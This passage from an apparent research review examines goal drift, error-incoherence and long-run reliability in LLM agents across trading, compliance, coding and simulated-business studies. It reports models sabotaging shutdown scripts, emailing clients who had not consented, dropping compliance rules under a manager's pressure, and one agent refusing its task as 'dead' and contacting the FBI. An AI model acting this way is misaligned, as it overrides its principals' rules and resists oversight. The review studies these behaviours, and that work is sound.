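Menon and colleagues ran a related test with all their models. The older instructions required the agent to use its whole quarterly budget for the goal but did not cover existing holdings, so an agent could reasonably leave them alone. The researchers compared these with a version that added one line to specify that old investments counted too. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini struggled under the older instructions but consistently recovered under the clearer ones, so much of its apparent drift came from ambiguity. The other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini without reasoning did marginally worse.

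*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested a more extreme kind of ambiguity. An agent at a simulated wealth manager in Hong Kong had to email quarterly updates to clients. Recipients had to be existing clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to marketing, which left 14 eligible people in a database of 415 records. A manager sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never lifted any of the rules. When the agent's instructions included the rules, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions described its role only as helping with client communications, it did so in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 people.

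The agent with vague instructions drifted far from the firm's rules, but nobody had told it those rules, so there is little reason to think its goal changed. The agent that knew the rules still searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs, though it usually decided not to email them. The measured drift therefore depends on whether the observer counts searches or emails.

Which rule the agent dropped to widen the pool depended on how many people this would add. In these records, dropping the investor rule would have raised the pool from 14 to 94, and dropping the consent rule would have raised it to 140. The agent dropped the investor rule. In another dataset, dropping the investor rule gave only 19 people and dropping the consent rule gave 140, and the agent dropped the consent rule in every run. Voroshilov concludes that the agent drops whichever rule lets it reach the most recipients,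 regardless of the rule's legal weight. The first dataset doesn't fit this conclusion well, since dropping the consent rule would have reached more people. The agent may have preferred to keep the consent rule as long as it could reach a decent number of people without breaking it.

### Obedience to a newer instruction

An agent might also drift because it treats the latest message as its new instructions. To test this, Menon and colleagues gave models a profit goal in the standing instructions, followed immediately by a user message to minimise emissions, with no other pressure. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to the standing instructions in every run, and Qwen did so the next most often. Gemini, and Claude without reasoning, usually followed the user.

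These results don't match the pattern of drift. Gemini and Claude obeyed a plain instruction from the user, yet had ignored 30 quarters of emails that only hinted at the same thing. Qwen was fairly good at putting the standing instructions first, but it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. Obedience to the user is therefore a poor explanation for Qwen's behaviour after the takeover, and copying is a better one.

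In a goal-reversal trial, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The experimenters then edited its original instructions, without announcing the change, so that the goal was to minimise emissions. An obedient agent should switch, while one that copies its transcript should keep seeking profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen consistently kept seeking profit, as did Claude without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and in one run it said it had been doing "the complete opposite" of its mandate.

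The models that kept seeking profit may have assumed that somebody had approved it, rather than copying blindly, because the edited transcript showed 15 quarters of profit-seeking under instructions to cut emissions. The pressure messages also switched to favoring profit at the edit, so they pushed the models in the same direction as copying. A version without these messages would be a cleaner test of copying.

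A conflicting instruction doesn't always change what an agent does. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote with a short marker comment. In some sessions, a second file included an instruction not to put comments of that kind inside functions. The second instruction made no detectable difference to how often the agent wrote the marker.

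### Does drift build up over time?

McMillan found that the odds of the agent including the marker were about 5.6% lower for each additional function it wrote in a session. The decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and its shape depended on the task. Most of the 1,650 sessions had no conflicting instruction, so the agent's compliance could fall without a competing goal.

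A growing number of failures doesn't by itself show that an agent is getting worse. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of abandoning its task at each step, about 18% of runs will have failed after 20 steps. To detect drift, an observer needs the hazard, which is the chance of failure at a given step among the runs that haven't yet failed.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 episodes in which eight mostly small or older models took a version of the marshmallow test, where a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either ate its marshmallow, which ended the episode with a reward of 1, or waited. Waiting to the end earned 2. The experimenters varied the agent's age, how much it liked marshmallows, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before choosing,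 which gave 64 combinations.

Agents ate early in about one episode in six. About 6% of all agents did so at the first step, before they had time to drift, so more than a third of the early eating reflects how the agent started. The survival curves, which show the share of agents still waiting after each step, had three broad shapes. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant risk of eating at each step. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, most of the risk came early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a higher risk near the start and again late in the episode. Only the late rise looks like drift that builds up over time.

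The persona had the largest effect. An agent playing a child had 8.65 times an adult's odds of eating at any given step, and one playing an elderly person had 5.6 times an adult's odds. If an adult's chance at some step were 1%, a child's would be about 8%. Agents told that they craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those told nothing about their tastes. Forced self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices had no detectable effect.

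These results don't show that the agents lost their goal, because the rules allowed them to eat at any time, and an agent told to be a child who craves marshmallows may simply be playing its part. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause, since the choice was the same at every step and the agent could always see which step it had reached. The agents' explanations are no better as evidence. Among agents that ate early, mentions of temptation were common in the first steps, and mentions of tiredness became more common later. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models had learned how people describe waiting, not that they were running out of willpower.

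Drift may also level off. In *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), three open models took part in rewriting tasks and played customers with a fixed goal, for up to about ten turns. At each turn, the experimenters measured how far the model's probabilities for the next words differed from GPT-4.1's. The gap moved around a steady level, and reminders of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

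That evidence is weaker than it sounds. A gap that starts large and stays large shows that two models write differently, which isn't drift. Dongre and colleagues also argue that something pulls the gap back to its usual level, because large values tend to be followed by decreases. But any series that varies randomly around a fixed average does this. Ten turns is also short compared with the 64-quarter phases in the trading trial, where most models drifted more as the phase got longer.

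### Values the model already had

GPT-5-mini resisted pressure in the trading simulation but gave way completely in a coding trial. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one instruction favoured convenience over security by requiring the agent to write passwords directly into the code. They added code comments in favour of the other value. They then swapped the two values, and also ran each instruction without the comments.

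GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave up convenience to protect security, and data quality to protect privacy, but rarely did the reverse. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave up privacy for data quality. When told to make the code fast at the expense of a security check, GPT-5-mini complied at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. Another model, used to look for openly planned violations, found the same rise from 0 to 100%.

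Reversing the roles helps separate a preference from plain obedience. An agent that obeys the last comment it read, or one that makes scattered errors, should drift about equally in both directions, but these agents mostly drifted one way. The comparison is imperfect because the comments for the two sides may not have been equally persuasive, and some were close to orders. One said that outside auditors had flagged raw personal data as a critical problem, and it banned the use of such data with immediate effect. An agent that reads this has a good reason to reconsider its instructions.

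Violations also occurred without hostile comments. GPT-5-mini and Grok increasingly failed to write the passwords into the code, but the second model detected no sign that they had planned this, so these failures may have been ordinary lapses.

Menon and colleagues' second setting, an emergency room, also involves a conflict of values. The agent has to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, however ill they are, while it receives messages that report deaths and threaten prosecution. Drift is the fraction of insured-uninsured pairs that the agent orders wrongly. With two patients of each kind there are four pairs, so placing one uninsured patient ahead of one insured patient gives a drift of 0.25.

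Most of the newer models followed the insurance rule under pressure. Gemini without reasoning and Claude with reasoning drifted, though neither had done so under pressure in the trading simulation. Concern for the sickest patients might explain this, but Menon and colleagues didn't test it separately. When the models took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, nearly all recovered, and only Qwen still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may have helped. Recovery may also have been easier because patients leave the queue when a doctor sees them, so old mistakes disappear, while unwanted stocks stay in a portfolio until the agent sells them.

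If GPT-5-mini gives up speed for security because its training taught it to care about security, it had that value before the episode began. The comments may only have made the value strong enough to outweigh the instruction. An experimenter could test whether a drifting agent has taken on a goal by offering it a new way to pursue that goal. For example, the experimenter could let a fund manager that has drifted towards low emissions buy carbon credits, which appear nowhere in its transcript and reduce profits. An agent that now wants lower emissions has a reason to buy the credits, while one that is only repeating its earlier kind of purchase should keep choosing the same sort of stock.

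## Differences between repeated runs of the same task

The drift trials mostly test for a lean in one direction within an episode. Researchers can also run the same task many times and compare the results. An agent with the wrong goal would probably fail in much the same way each time, and an agent with no stable goal would probably fail in different ways, but there are exceptions to both patterns, including some state-tracking slips.

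### The hot mess hypothesis

In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume instead that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently. If Sohl-Dickstein is right, a powerful AI that went wrong would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue an unwanted goal single-mindedly.

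Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a survey of 14 scientists he knew. Some of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Among living things, organisations and AI models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermined itself. A large company, for example, could have dozens of aims and still pursue them all efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that intelligent entities may look incoherent only because people understand less of what they do. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone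 but do many more things that puzzle us. The survey is therefore better evidence about how people see intelligent entities than about how those entities behave.

A footnote to the post contains a testable version of the hot mess hypothesis. An AI's behaviour can differ from what people want because of bias, which is consistent error in one direction, or variance, which is unpredictability. The hypothesis predicts that variance will account for most failures of very intelligent systems.

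### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this version on language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. When a task has a numerical target, the method splits the average squared error over many runs into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the target and the agent's average result. Variance is the average squared distance between a single result and that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error.

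Suppose the target is 1. One agent scores 0.4 in every run, and another scores 0 or 1 equally often.

| Agent | Average score | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always scores 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Scores 0 or 1 equally often | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

All of the first agent's error is bias, while the second agent's is half bias and half variance. The second agent is right half the time, but its average result still misses the target.

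On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence (variance divided by error) equals the success rate, so it is a poor guide to how confused an agent is. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, bias² is (1 − *p*)², variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and error, their sum, is 1 − *p*. Dividing variance by error leaves *p*. A shop agent that pays a bill in nine runs out of ten therefore scores 0.9, and one that pays it in one run out of ten scores 0.1.

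For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the formula that compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. They scored a set of questions by dividing its total variance by its total error.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. They collected at least 30 answers to each question or runs of each task. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they used ten sets of example questions and sampled three answers with each. On SWE-bench, where an agent fixes reported problems in real software, they recorded which automatic tests the finished code passed. Failing a test in all 30 runs counted as pure bias, even if a different mistake had caused each failure.

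The researchers also asked the models safety questions, for instance about self-preservation and whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. Some questions had answer options and some were open-ended. The open-ended questions had no target answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence or variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Questions with longer reasoning were also harder, since accuracy on them was lower. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the answers with more reasoning had much higher error-incoherence. The same was true of coding runs with more actions.

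The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

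Letting the models reason for longer reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected in theory, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. Averaging four runs of the agent that scores 0 or 1 would cut its variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging is rarely practical for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as emailing a supplier can't be averaged.

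The last experiment used small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimizer, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

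In this experiment, "variance" means differences between starting points, because the networks always produced their most probable output. The larger networks had a higher share of variance because they aimed more accurately at the right point. This is evidence against treating high variance as a sign that an agent has no goal.

### Can a tiny error say anything about goals?

The LessWrong user RobertM criticised the study in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance accounts for at least 99.9% of its error, but the error is so small that the model could still pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question, meanwhile, is perfectly coherent by the study's measure.

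In a reply to RobertM, one of the study's authors accepted the point about the broken model but argued that mostly variable errors would be reassuring. The author reasoned that if a model with such errors pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would be less likely to stay the same across copies or over time, but made an exception for models whose training had rewarded a harmful goal. The prediction about copies is reasonable. The prediction about time needs separate evidence, because comparing final results doesn't show whether each copy kept its goal throughout its run.

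RobertM also argued that the size results were mixed and that the paper emphasised the ones that suited its hypothesis. On MMLU and GPQA, error-incoherence in the Gemma 3 family fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. The author replied that error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three settings, the survey and the imitation optimizer. Neither is strong evidence about language models, because the survey collected opinions and the optimizer experiment used tiny networks. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues more fairly describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

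RobertM doubted that the optimizer experiment is evidence about dangerous goals, because the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability and not from trying to reach a different point. The same objection applies to most of the multiple-choice questions, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question is probably misinformed about chemistry.

### Accurate models can look incoherent

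Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem with the size results. In the multiple-choice tests of model size, each answer was a single letter. The logarithmic formula treats a majority for one letter as near-certainty, so when the most common answer is right, almost all the error counts as variance. For a single question, the score is roughly

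error-incoherence ≈ share of answers that differ from the most common one / share of answers that are wrong

Graham and colleagues ran the original study's code on some invented results, each consisting of nine answers to one question:

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore gets a higher score than one that answers at random.

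This can make error-incoherence rise with model size even if larger models change their answers less often. Suppose two models answer two questions ten times each. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to the first question and is right eight times on the second. It departs from its most common answer twice and is wrong 12 times, so its error-incoherence is 2/12, or about 0.17. The larger model is always right on the first question and is right nine times on the second. It departs from its most common answer once and is wrong once, so its error-incoherence is 1.

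Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original answers with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families. They found the same on GPQA. These results are good evidence that larger models in these families answered more consistently, even on the hardest questions.

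The finding about reasoning length holds up better against this objection. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, so the flaw in the formula should tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose.

### Does longer reasoning scatter a model's answers?

The effect of length may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short argument may make only one answer seem plausible, while longer arguments could support three or four. Long answers would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question can't rule this out, because arguments of different lengths may be able to reach different conclusions.

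To test this, an experimenter has to control how much the model reasons rather than let it vary. The larger reasoning allowances in Hägele and colleagues' study come closest to this, and they slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models. This suggests that extra reasoning isn't generally harmful. A model may reason for an unusually long time because it is already unsure.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and collected eight answers to each question in each mode. The main measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if four of five wrong answers are the same, six of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.6.

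Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five question sets. For the smaller model, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of maths problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Models get fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, so Althoubi also compared only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. Wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine cases with enough data.

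Althoubi's result concerns only wrong answers, so it need not contradict the finding that long reasoning makes answers more varied. Suppose a model gives the right answer six times and the same wrong answer four times. Its wrong answers all match, so it gets the highest possible score on Althoubi's measure, but its error-incoherence is also close to 1. Switching reasoning on also differs from reasoning for longer. Althoubi cites a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied and less accurate.

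### Variation that isn't confusion

An agent with a stable goal may also have good reasons to act differently from run to run. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look highly incoherent. Another example is the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver who can't remember whether he has already passed an exit does best by choosing at random whether to turn off.

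Graham and colleagues discuss two more causes of variation between runs, ambiguity and indifference. In some tests, models told to allow a shutdown sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish their work. The sabotage largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, so different runs had apparently interpreted an unclear instruction differently. In other tests, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. GPT-4o chose a neutral option every time researchers offered one, so some of the earlier variation may have come from a lack of preference.

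To reduce both effects, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question.

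Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of data did much worse. One, fine-tuned to write insecure code, averaged the equivalent of about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. When asked whether it had goals that its developers didn't intend, it claimed in one answer to want maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. Each answer is consistent on its own, so an observer who saw only one might think the model had a definite goal. The model's score on a maths test also fell by 16 percentage points, so reduced ability may explain some of its inconsistency.

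The low figure for ordinary models doesn't show that they are coherent agents. The models answered single questions without tools, and Graham and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse.

### High variance without slips, and slips without variance

Replying to RobertM's post, another of the study's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The author said they had measured "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning how alike a model's errors are in separate runs, and had not studied whether errors within one transcript go together. The researchers later changed their term from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and toned down some of their claims about future AI.

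The distinction matters for state-tracking slips because an agent can be consistent in either sense without being consistent in the other:

| | Runs differ | Runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| **Slips within runs** | The agent forgets a different promise each time | The agent forgets the same promise every time |
| **No slips** | The agent picks a goal at random at the start and pursues it flawlessly | The agent pursues the same goal flawlessly every time |

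Suppose the owner starts ten copies of the shop agent. On the first morning, five decide to maximise profit and five decide to win a design award. Each copy writes its aim in its notes, makes only promises that serve that aim, and keeps them all. The results differ widely between copies, so error-incoherence is high, but no transcript contains a state-tracking slip. Maximum entropy goal-directedness could be high when measured for each copy separately but low when measured for all ten together.

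A commenter on RobertM's post argued that such an agent would be unstable, because an agent that lost track of its earlier state might pick a different goal the next day. Whether this happens depends on whether the goal stays in the agent's context. In the guessing games, models almost always kept a choice that was written in the conversation and often changed one that wasn't. If compaction removed the copies' notes about the design award, some of them might start pursuing profit halfway through, and slips would then appear.

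In the opposite case, a faulty summary drops the same promise from every copy's history. Every transcript then contains a slip, but error-incoherence on the payment is zero. One of the study's authors told RobertM that a scheming AI would show up as bias because it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. That may be true, but the faulty summary also shows up as bias.

Models repeat some tracking errors from run to run. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models that can read images on a path-following task, running each model three times on every image. The answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two of a model's runs on an image both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are far too many possible sequences for this to be chance. The models probably misread certain images in the same way each time.

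Agents with tools can be consistently wrong too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents whose actions varied less between runs were usually right more often, partly because easy tasks produce both consistency and success. An annotator reviewed the cases where agents behaved consistently but were marked wrong, and judged about 70% to be real errors and the rest to be differences in wording.

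### Do errors within one run go together?

Several later studies looked at errors within a single run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a constant chance of error at every step as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely. In one set of coding runs with GPT-4, attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made later edits more likely to fail, or those files may have been harder to edit.

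*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify every mistake in a collection of failed runs as either a root fault (a new error) or a cascade (a result of an earlier one). Only 35% of mistakes in the largest family, which included invalid commands and repeated actions, were root faults. Agents caught their own mistakes in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. One forgotten promise could therefore lead to many later contradictions without the agent noticing.

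The connection between different kinds of error is weaker in long stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that stories with more factual contradictions also tended to have more contradictions about characters (a correlation of 0.30), settings (0.26) and the timeline (0.18). Style inconsistencies were almost unrelated to the other kinds of error. These correlations are modest, and a common cause such as poor recall of earlier text could explain them.

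These studies show that errors within a run are connected, but an observer who wants to know about goals also needs to know whether the errors push in the same direction. Suppose the shop agent makes ten bookkeeping errors in every run. The observer scores each error +1 if it leaves the shop richer and −1 if it leaves the shop poorer, then splits the variance of all the scores:

total variance = variance between run averages + average variance within runs

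One agent's errors all help the shop in half of its runs and all hurt it in the other half, while another agent's errors help or hurt at random. Both agents have an average score of 0 and a total variance of 1. All of the first agent's variance lies between runs, while about 0.1 of the second's lies between runs and 0.9 within them. Comparing a single payment across many runs would not reveal this difference, because both agents' errors on that payment would help and hurt the shop about equally often.

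Even if all the errors in a run help the shop, that doesn't prove the agent was trying to help it, because the errors may all follow from one false record, such as a bill wrongly marked as paid. Ten errors with separate causes that all favoured the shop would be much stronger evidence of a goal.

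## Simulated businesses and deployed agents

Some of the longest agent runs researchers have studied come from simulated businesses, in which a language model runs a shop or startup for months of simulated time. The assigned goal is nearly always to make money. An agent has thousands of chances to lose track of an order or break a promise, so even a very reliable one will probably slip at some point.

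### How small error rates add up

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. The other 63% of runs contain at least one error, however firmly the agent pursues its goal. Over 2,000 steps, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time still makes at least one error in about 86% of runs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to ask how long a task an agent can complete. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* after which a share *s* of runs is still free of errors is

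*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

If *s*, the chance of completing the whole task, is set at one half, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can handle a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can handle about 693. Improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent handle a task ten times as long.

The formula assumes a constant chance of error and no repairs. Under those assumptions, an agent that errs on 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a lasting error. If it corrects nine errors out of ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

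### Whether errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn it gets one of the words and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each turn only on whether the model added correctly to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't count again.

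Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

The longer transcript might have caused this, or the model might have been influenced by its earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length matters. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect under the same conditions. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the share of errors in the history increased.

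Versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Deleting the history also helped the models that don't reason, but telling them to check their work helped only partly.

Nothing in this task competes with the goal, and the model has all the information it needs. A cluster of errors late in a run can therefore come from the transcript itself, much as some models acting as fund managers in the goal-drift trials continued a pattern of purchases that another model had begun. It isn't clear how far the protection provided by reasoning extends to other tasks. A model adding up numbers needs only the last total from its earlier answers, but an agent running a shop has to look back at what it ordered and promised.

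### A vending machine and a late delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to do physical work such as filling the machine. The agent's input includes only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can write notes and read them back. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

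Each model had five runs, and every model had some that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

Many of these failures began when the agent saw the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation email and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to put them in the machine. The delivery often came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents usually looked for some other cause.

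In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misremembered the bankruptcy rule, thinking that ten days without sales would end the business. It tried to contact a support team that didn't exist, then announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. The program prompted it to continue its mission, but it refused because the business was "dead". Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent the supplier increasingly furious emails and eventually demanded more than $30,000 within one second.

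Backlund and Petersson checked whether these breakdowns happened when the agent's 30,000-token window filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the window became full. The correlation was only 0.17, but it rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose sales stopped on day 25 and whose window filled on day 111. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, because a model that does little each day will tend to reach both points later.

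Better evidence comes from comparing when each model's context window filled with when its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse. So a full window doesn't trigger a breakdown. But an agent only starts to lose old messages when its window fills, and Sonnet could still have lost something important 51 days later.

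In the delivery slip, the agent remembered the date but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the error doesn't depend on lost messages. It still fits the lost-information reading.

### Longer tests and newer models

Later simulations rely more on the agent's own notes. In *YC-Bench*, the agent runs a simulated startup and sees only its latest 20 turns. About a third of clients secretly increase the amount of work after the agent accepts a job, so the agent has to notice this and write it down. *YC-Bench* reports that two-thirds of runs never recorded a client to avoid. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best results, kept a list of them, but in its weakest run it accepted a job from a client on that list. Grok 4.20 noted that it was running out of money, then took a job from a client whose jobs it had always failed. More history didn't reliably help. Of the four models tested with different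 windows, three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four got worse beyond that.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop for 365 days, using records of almost 100,000 real products. The researchers ran eight models three times in each of two agent programs, for 48 runs in total. One program provided little more than the shop's tools, while the other added planning, memory and the ability to run code. Besides money, the researchers tracked how often the agent acted, and most models became less active as the year went on. The best combination of model and program earned 27.3% of what three people with no experience of online selling earned on average.

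In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a software company for 500 days. At the start of each simulated week, the program clears the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Only three of the 16 models tested finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. The agents also forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three of the weakest models. These forecasts test an agent's beliefs separately from its decisions. If an agent predicts its losses accurately and then does nothing about them, false beliefs are a less likely explanation for those losses.

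| Study | Runs per model | Best model | Its result | Variation between its runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson | 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 on average, from $500 | Worst run $476 |
| He and colleagues | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million on average, from $200,000 | One run $750,000 |
| Shi and colleagues | 3 in each program | Qwen3.7-Max | 59,460 yuan on average, from 3,000 | Standard deviation 55% of the average |
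| Chen and colleagues | 3 | Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million in its best run, from $1 million | One run in three went bankrupt |

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor to Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Each model's score is its average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

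Results vary widely between runs, but the amount of variation isn't fixed for a given model. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run of *CEO-Bench* and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, although all three began with the same random seed. In *MerchantBench*, with the simpler program, the same model was the steadiest, with a standard deviation of 3.3% of its average.

Growth also exaggerates small differences. A business that grows by 1% a day is about 38 times its original size after a year, while one that grows by 1.2% a day is about 78 times. Two agents could pursue profit in nearly the same way and finish with very different amounts of money.

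### What agents did after a slip

Final profit doesn't show whether an agent returned to its goal after a slip. Two agents could finish with $3,000 even if one earned steadily until day 200 and then gave up, while the other lost a month to a misunderstanding, recovered and traded until the end of the year.

The simulations contain a few clear recoveries. In one *MerchantBench* run, Qwen3.7-Max decided on day 282 that the year would end on day 285, so it stopped adding products to its shop, although 83 days remained. It corrected the mistake when day 285 passed and the simulation continued. This is one of the best examples of the lost-information reading in these studies. Adding products is pointless in the last three days, so the agent's behaviour made sense given its false belief, and the behaviour changed once the agent corrected that belief.

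Gemini 2.0 Flash took longer to recover in the original vending test. It declared that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. Eventually it reread a delivery email, noticed that the date was after its attempt to fill the machine, and worked out what had happened. It then restocked and made some sales. Backlund and Petersson describe such recoveries as rare.

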